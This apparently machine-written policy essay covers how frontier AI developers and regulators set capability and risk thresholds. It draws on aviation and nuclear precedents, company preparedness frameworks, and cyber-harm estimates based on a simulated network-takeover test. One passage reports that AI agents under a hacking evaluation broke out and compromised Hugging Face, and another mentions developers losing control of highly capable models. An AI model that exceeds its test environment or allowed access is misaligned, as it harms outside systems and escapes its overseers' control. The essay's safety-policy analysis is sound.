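# Setting a safe level of AI capability in advance, and the argument for going ahead while watching for harm

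## What "safe enough" means and how other industries decide it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that build these models regularly have to decide whether to train a more capable new model further, release it to everyone, release it to a few customers or hold it back. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these "go/no-go decisions" and observe that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they make them. There is no agreed answer to how capable a model may be before going ahead stops being safe enough, and people who build and regulate AI draw quite different conclusions from the lack of one.

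A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or explaining a laboratory procedure. A hazard is a way harm could happen. For example, a thief could use the model to break into a bank, or the model could delete records without being asked. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on who can reach the model, how many of those people want to do damage, and how well the rest of society has prepared. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against its theft.

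A simple formula ties these terms together for deliberate misuse:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm done by each success

Suppose criminals try to break into hospital networks 200 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. If a new model helps them succeed 5% of the time, expected harm rises to $50 million. The criminals' improvement, from 2% to 5%, is the model's uplift, and the extra $30 million is its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. If safeguards hold the success rate down to 3%, the marginal risk falls to $10 million. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

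Expected harm is an average, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people and the certain death of ten people both count as ten expected deaths. Few people would call them equally bad. Regulators of dangerous industries often deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

### A question of fact joined to a question of value

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. How much harm a system is likely to do is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer. Testing the model cannot settle how much harm is acceptable, in return for what benefit, or who has the authority to decide, because these are value judgments.

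Both questions arise in a safety case, a structured argument in which a developer sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer checks the argument before it goes to the decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The rest of the sketch is evidence and inference, such as test results, expert opinion, and forecasts of how the model might improve after release. None of this determines the one-in-ten-million threshold. Somebody has to choose it, and the same evidence could support the opposite decision if the threshold were stricter or looser.

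Authorities in other fields have set very different limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison across industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Better accident data would not close that gap, because the figures reflect how much risk each authority will tolerate.

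Anyone who sets such a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much money and delay a reduction in risk is worth, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Even measuring harm and benefit in a common unit is difficult. Maritime regulators took a ratio from aviation, the amount of benefit that outweighs the risk of one death, and applied it to ships, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

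Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to decide what is safe enough, and note that for now companies decide this implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments alone should set the thresholds at which developers must add protections, but they did not agree on how to justify any specific threshold. The questionnaire had no direct question about whether thresholds were the right tool, so the survey is better evidence about who should set them than about whether to use them.

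### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

Commercial aviation and nuclear power define "safe enough" numerically. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for manufacturers, gives the limits for American airliners. It sets permitted probabilities for failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more faults. The worse the consequences, the lower the permitted probability. British nuclear regulators use two figures with a band between them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its objectives relative to the risks people already face.

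| Activity | Harm | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | "Major" failure condition: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | FAA |
| US airliners | "Hazardous": serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million per flight hour | FAA |
| US airliners | "Catastrophic": multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | FAA |
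| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
| US nuclear plants | Prompt death of an average person nearby in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents | NRC |
| US nuclear plants | Cancer death among people nearby from the plant's operation | 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes | NRC |

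When a risk falls between two such figures, many industries require it to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics say the rule is vague and stifles innovation.

The aviation figure of one in a billion looks very exact, and its history is rougher than its appearance. In the 1960s British regulators who were preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and reasoned that all the catastrophic system failures on the new aircraft together should stay below one in ten million. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions,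 and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. The calculation also rests on a value judgement that the accident rate of the day was a fair standard for a new aircraft. The FAA has kept the number because airliners' safety record in service is still acceptable, but it cautions that the figure is not a goal for accident rates. A manufacturer also cannot pass on the calculation alone. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a calculated one in a billion counts for little if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

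Nuclear regulators took longer to set a number. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the phrase. For two decades, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, officials licensed reactors without directly addressing "how safe is safe enough?" They worked from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about accidents and relied on several layers of protection. The government published the first method for estimating the risk of an ordinary power reactor in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, two official inquiries asked the NRC to spell out its safety objectives. The NRC's advisory committee on reactors proposed a first set of trial goals in 1980, and the NRC adopted the final policy in 1986.

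That 1980 proposal is unusually open about its value judgements. The committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large power station produces in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. It valued further improvements at up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. It also counted deaths in a single large accident somewhat more heavily than the same number spread over many small ones. The NRC history describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". The resulting policy was not a binding regulation, but it shaped the guidelines NRC staff use to judge whether an existing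 plant needs new safety equipment.

### What made the numbers possible

Aviation and nuclear power could both use records of past failures to estimate risk. Manufacturers calculate an aircraft's reliability from the service history of the same or similar parts over long periods of routine flying. Nuclear engineers had very few core meltdowns to study, so they counted failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, which were common enough to measure, and combined those rates for each sequence of failures that could lead to a meltdown.

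That second method depends on knowing the paths. An aircraft manufacturer must list the ways each system can fail, trace what each failure does to the aircraft and its occupants, and look for a common cause, such as a fire or a burst tyre, that could disable several supposedly independent parts at once. If the list omits an important path, the final probability is wrong even if the data on individual parts are good.

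An aircraft's design and use also stay fixed. The FAA's finding applies to an aircraft built to the approved design, flown by approved procedures and maintained in the approved way. A manufacturer that modifies the aircraft must assess how the change affects safety.

Where these conditions fail, regulators in the same industries drop the numerical limit or stop relying on it. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rules, because evacuations begin in too many different ways to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The nuclear committee of 1980 proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. It thought sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it hard to show with much confidence that a plant did far better than that, so it also proposed a limit on how often a melt should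 lead to a large release of radioactive material. Sabotage is the clearest example of the difficulty, because a saboteur picks the weak point on purpose and past rates of mechanical failure are little help in predicting what he will do. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says aviation's limits rest on empirical data and well-understood failure modes, and that AI has no comparable record.

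### Acceptable risk, and the problem of timing

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer an acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and skiing with estimates of their benefits, on the theory that a society reveals by trial and error which risks it will accept. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them, and that the risk they accept rises steeply with the benefit. Some regulators have since set limits the same way, using the risks that people already accept on the road or from competing sources of power.

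Starr's method assumes that people knew the risks and had a real choice, and that what they tolerated in the past is a good guide to what they should tolerate now. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged these assumptions in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They examined three ways of deciding, which were relying on professional judgement, extending the levels of risk that society has tolerated before, and formally analysing costs and benefits. They found that each brings in values that its users seldom state. Their more lasting point is that people accept options, each with a risk, a benefit and a set of alternatives, rather than risks in isolation. A risk that is acceptable when the alternatives are poor can therefore be unacceptable when a safer one is available. The 1980 comparison between nuclear power and coal has this form.

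All of this supposes that someone can estimate the risk. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what happens when they cannot. While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they do not yet know which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are plain, factories, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission judged its most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and preferring technologies and policies that people can correct or reverse at a tolerable cost.

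The dilemma separates acting before harm from acting after it starts. Precaution means restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen. Acting after harm starts takes monitoring, which means watching models in use and the world around them for signs of harm, and resilience, the capacity of a society or system to limit harm and recover from it. Aviation and nuclear power do both. An aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers, while the nuclear safety goals were largely a response to Three Mile Island.

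For frontier models, people disagree about what should be done first and how much should wait on it. Some argue that people can and should set danger levels before any model reaches them. Others argue that development should go ahead and people should respond to harms as they appear. A third group argues that development should slow or stop until someone can name a safe level.

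## The case for setting danger thresholds in advance

Supporters of setting thresholds in advance ask developers to name particular dangerous abilities and to decide, before any model has one, what will happen when a model acquires it. They call each of these abilities a capability threshold, meaning that a model that reaches it triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. They do not claim to know one level of AI capability that is safe for every purpose.

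A danger threshold is harder for a company to dismiss if it was set early. By the time a company tests a finished model, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something similar. Its managers then have strong incentives to conclude that any risk the tests found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they think setting the threshold beforehand helps to prevent it. They also recognize that the same pressure could lead a company that cannot change the threshold to underestimate the risk instead. To counter this, they suggest outside assessors, checks by regulators, and splitting a risk into steps that different people estimate, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate.

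Setting a threshold early also gives a company time to prepare. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools, could find previously unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI had written the standard nearly sixteen months before the August warning. The confirmation came only 25 days after that warning, which would have been very little time to design safeguards from scratch.

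A conditional promise restricts nobody until a danger is near, though companies must test their models in the meantime. A company may freely release a model that cannot help with a weapon, even if later models might. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can sign the same promise, because sceptics expect that it will never restrict them.

### How an if-then commitment works

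Supporters call the promise an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will strengthen its security, control who can use the model and monitor use in real time. In practice the commitment has four steps:

1. Name the capability. The company picks a way that serious harm could happen, works out what stops people from doing it today, and states which ability in a model would remove that obstacle.
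2. Test for it. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the real ability.
3. Apply the safeguards. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company may proceed. If it reaches the threshold, the company puts the promised safeguards in place and examines the risk that remains, often by asking specialists to try to break through.
4. Stop if the safeguards are missing or do not work. The company holds the model back, or halts its training, until they do.

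A policy can set more than one threshold for the same danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because its developers could lose control of it or thieves could steal it.

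Not every AI company sets conditions for halting development or release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of twelve published safety policies. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

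### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first of these policies in 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December that year with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as a "living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The governments said they intended to identify their own thresholds. But the commitments let each developer choose whether to define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or something else. Nearly two years later, *Toward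 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

By 2026, part of the promise had become a legal duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, cover catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU code.

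These laws rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a common threshold, because there isn't one. A company that writes a lax threshold and keeps to it complies with that part of the law. The EU does set one common threshold, based on the computation used to train a model, and places extra duties on developers above 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues regard computation as a useful first filter because developers can measure and forecast it easily, but it is too loosely related to danger to be the basis for deciding whether a model may go ahead.

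### Using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm, whatever the model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider it more principled than a capability threshold because it refers directly to what people care about. A capability threshold may cover a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Companies that set capability thresholds one at a time may also tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another without noticing. Measuring both risks in deaths or dollars allows companies to compare them.

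Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from a frontier model. Few incidents have happened, experts poorly understand why the models fail, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and weak points. Evaluators can test a model's abilities with much less uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using the principled limit, on risk, to set the testable one, on capability. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the paths from an ability to a harm, finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level the capability threshold.

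In the hospital example from earlier, each percentage point added to the criminals' success rate causes 200 attempts × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year, in harm. If a regulator accepts at most $10 million of added harm, the threshold belongs where a model's help would raise the success rate from 2% to 3%. The company looks for a test score that corresponds to that much help and checks the score from then on.

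One objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has so many uses that its developer can't foresee them all or be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a reason to limit the scope of risk thresholds, which they would apply mainly where a single event could cause large-scale harm and where no other business operates between the developer and the user.

They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose risk estimates indicate that a capability threshold is too lax might keep it anyway, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that setting thresholds in advance was meant to remove.

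Few companies have completed the whole procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual practice as setting capability thresholds, using capability as a proxy for risk. It also finds that developers measure a model's added risk against quite different baselines.

### How three companies word their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compare frameworks from OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Anthropic (April 2026). If a company has two levels for biology, the table shows the lower one.

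| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | No threshold |
| Biological weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | "uplift in reference scenarios" for "low to medium resourced actors" | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
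| AI that speeds up AI research | A generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation |

All three biology thresholds describe a fairly unskilled person getting substantial help with a weapon that already exists, but the cyber thresholds differ. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a danger whose exact threshold was "not clear at present". It dropped the category when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 but kept testing for the ability.

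Most of the wording in these thresholds depends on adjectives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* singles out "meaningful uplift", which describes a real danger but gives no quantity that anyone could enforce. Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biology threshold. It added that, read literally, "many models already" give significant help of the kind described in the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. It treated neither reading as the intended one and said it would probably revise the wording. An outsider would have had little basis at the time for holding the company to that threshold.

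Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical level. When OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, it still used the framework's existing levels.

### Putting the thresholds into a common unit

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that every company shares and outsiders can check. They fear that a company with a vague threshold can claim to be as safe as a stricter rival while releasing models faster, which pushes the rival to loosen its own threshold. Companies have acknowledged that their precautions do limited good if others skip them, and some policies allow a company to relax its rules in that case.

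For cyberattacks, they apply the expected-harm formula to ten kinds of attack, from password theft by low-skilled criminals to sabotage on a national scale. They anchor the calculation to an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide that sum among the ten kinds. They then estimate the extra harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview:

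added harm = extra attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

One of the ten kinds of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The model is assumed to add 5,000 attempts (10%), of which 60% succeed, at a further cost of $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added cost is $67.9 billion a year. This counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals who were already active also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, ransomware alone would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

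Next comes a multiplier for how widely the company releases the model. Access for any paying customer counts as 1.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, so that anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
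| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies about a hundredfold because a petty criminal rarely passes an identity check, while a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business. Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with the $1 billion in the Californian law and calculate that safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9) to bring the total below that. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes over a year.

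Very few of these inputs are measurements. The $500 billion comes from outside research, and the 60% success rate comes from a simulation. The division among ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the release multipliers are guesses, which the paper calls "author-calibrated priors". Estimating the 60% rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4% instead, and the paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. It also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added low-skilled crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

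The conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion holds despite all of this, but it holds too easily to help anyone set a threshold. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year, because low-skilled crime makes up most of the total. Models would have passed the $1 billion mark well before they gained the ability that the threshold is supposed to catch. The authors do not base their threshold on the dollar figures, and say it would stand if those figures changed.

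### A threshold based on a simulated attack

The proposed threshold uses a test that a team including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026. A model tries to break into a simulated corporate network and take it over, which requires 32 steps in sequence. It may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues collect these results:

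| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

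No model completed the attack before 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose requiring enhanced safeguards once a model completes the full attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They prefer this to a threshold such as 5%, because anyone who picks 5% has to justify choosing it over 4% or 6%.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a model's true completion rate precisely. Two completions out of ten give an estimate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. For six out of ten, it runs from about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the two April models is uncertain. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found three completions in ten. To allow for chance, the threshold takes effect only when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

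A single success, even a lucky one, is enough to meet that condition. The condition uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is zero when there are no successes and above zero when there is at least one. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.0025.

An unlucky series of runs can also hide the ability. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 92% chance in fifty. Ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The number of runs therefore matters as much as the rule, and Anterola and colleagues want it settled before testing. They would also fix the software around the model and the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million might succeed with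 more.

Even so, two companies and a regulator can all observe a completed attack, which isn't true of "meaningful uplift". Anterola and colleagues illustrate the point with the two models of April 2026, both of which would have crossed the proposed threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, set up a scheme for trusted users and published its test results. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so no published rule obliged it to restrict the model, though it could still choose to.

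The simulated attack is meant to test for the lowest of several danger levels. A higher level would cover finding new flaws in real software without human help, which some systems have already done. One project reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source programs. The highest level would cover breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. Outsiders could run the simulated attack today, but checking a company's claims about vetting, filters and protection against theft would require access to its internal data. No existing body can demand that access for a common threshold.

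### Biology and the speed of AI research

Anterola and colleagues apply their method to biological weapons and conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number, because every term in the formula lacks data. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often attempts succeed, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but they have no record of attacks with which to correct their estimates.

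A threshold based on testing is no better. It would need a test that today's models don't already score near the top of, that several independent groups have validated, and that covers the whole path from an idea to an attack. Anterola and colleagues find no such test. In a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, against roughly 22% for human experts, but knowledge is only one part of making a weapon. Anthropic's trials, in which participants write plans with and without a model's help, come closer to covering the full path. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the doubling that the company had chosen as a warning sign. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

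It is somewhat reassuring that an attacker must succeed at every stage, and that several stages involve physical work a chatbot cannot do. If a model raised the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, but the laboratory work succeeded 1% of the time, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.5% to 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this for long, because some stages can be completed in more than one way, and because laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers. For biology, they propose specifying in advance a threshold that takes effect when experts estimate that AI gives substantial help at the stages that now hold attackers back.

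For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed common threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. The danger is that models improve faster than anyone can test them or prepare defences. The threshold is based on wording from three companies. OpenAI's implies progress at five times the normal rate for several months, and Anthropic's implies double the rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both produce a year more progress than normal, because three months at five times the rate yields fifteen months' worth and a year at double the rate yields twenty-four. Google DeepMind's phrase is loose enough to fit both.

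Anterola and colleagues tried the fivefold threshold on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models gained about 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview they gained 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 a year. This is 2.66 times the earlier rate, well short of five. It exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own rule, but that rule covers progress over a year and also depends on whether automation plausibly explains much of it. The index can't show whether automation was responsible, since buying more computers would also speed up progress.

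### A shared scale

OpenAI's leaders have since called for common thresholds themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Their reason was again commercial pressure. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards. Shared thresholds would keep a cautious company from being put at that disadvantage. The proposal followed a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on how much their monitoring must improve before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes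 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Altman and Brockman would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and would also use other evaluations. They would base the first threshold on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable. They do not say what perplexity value would mark that threshold or who would enforce it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures to start a common scale, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

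## The case that no capability level can be named as safe

A common scale would let companies compare their models, but somebody would still have to say which point on it is safe. Many people doubt that any point is safe. They argue that the same capability does more damage in some circumstances than in others, that nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, that companies judge each model against a baseline that keeps rising, and that nobody has the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. These arguments are independent of each other, and some are stronger than others.

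### The same capability in different circumstances

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into company networks with a model's help, that each success does $1 million of damage, and that a regulator will tolerate at most $1 billion of damage a year. All of these numbers are hypothetical. The expected-harm formula gives the highest success rate that the regulator can tolerate:

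$1 billion ÷ (10,000 attempts × $1 million) = 10%

The table changes the circumstances and leaves the model alone.

| Circumstances | Attempts a year | Damage per success | Highest tolerable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Only a tenth of the attackers get access | 1,000 | $1 million | 100% |
| Each success does five times the damage | 10,000 | $5 million | 2% |
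| Both changes at once | 1,000 | $5 million | 20% |

If the company blocks 90% of attackers, even a model that never fails stays within the limit. If everyone has access and the victims have more to lose, a model that succeeds 2.5% of the time is too dangerous. The highest success rate that counts as safe therefore ranges from 2% to 100%, depending on who has access and how much the victims could lose. The release multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks reflect the same effect.

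The success rate also depends on the victims' defences. A model that breaks into 12% of networks is over the 10% limit. If companies then repair the flaws it exploits and its success rate drops to 4%, it comes back under the limit although the model hasn't changed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told a WIRED magazine panel that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years because defenders need time to adapt, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. If he is right, a given model does the most damage soon after its release.

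How much harm a model does also depends on its developer's security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk "does not come from AI models alone" but from the interaction of software, hardware and the way a company governs them, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. METR reported in August 2026 that, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached the site's data. On her account, equally capable agents would have done much less damage in a better-secured test.

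One reply is to state the circumstances along with the threshold. A developer could publish one success rate for public release and another for vetted customers, as in the table. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that each finding in an outside audit of an AI company list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes keeping such calculations up to date with Bayesian networks, which are models made of linked probabilities. When an analyst changes one estimate, such as how well email filters stop fraudulent messages, the network recalculates the others that depend on it.

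A simpler reply is that a limit can be useful without being exact. The safe speed on a road depends on the weather, the brakes, the driver and whether children are playing nearby, but road authorities set fixed limits anyway. A limit of 30 miles an hour is needlessly slow for a good driver on a dry, empty road and too fast on ice, where drivers have to go slower. It still rules out the most dangerous speeds, and anyone can check whether a driver is obeying it. A regulator in the example could likewise choose 2%, the strictest figure in the table, and accept that this would hold back some models that would have done little harm.

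This is a good answer to anyone who thinks thresholds are useless because circumstances vary, but road authorities have two advantages that AI regulators lack. They have records of many crashes, so they know roughly how much more dangerous a higher speed is. They can also take a dangerous driver off the road, whereas a company cannot recall an open-weight model or a stolen copy. Suppose every attack attempted with a company's model succeeds, and the company keeps the damage to $1 billion a year by shutting out nine-tenths of the attackers. If thieves publish the model, all 10,000 attempts succeed and the damage rises to $10 billion a year. A threshold that relies on restricted access is therefore no more dependable than the company's protection against theft, and anyone setting a threshold for an open-weight model has to assume that every attacker will get it.

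### Dangers that nobody listed

Unlike an aircraft, a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model might write a poem, fill in a tax return and operate a company's computers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI developers rarely specify what their systems are for. Without a stated purpose, it is hard to say what would count as a failure, let alone list every possible failure. Thresholds cover only the dangers that the people who set them thought of, so a model can stay below every threshold and still do harm in some other way.

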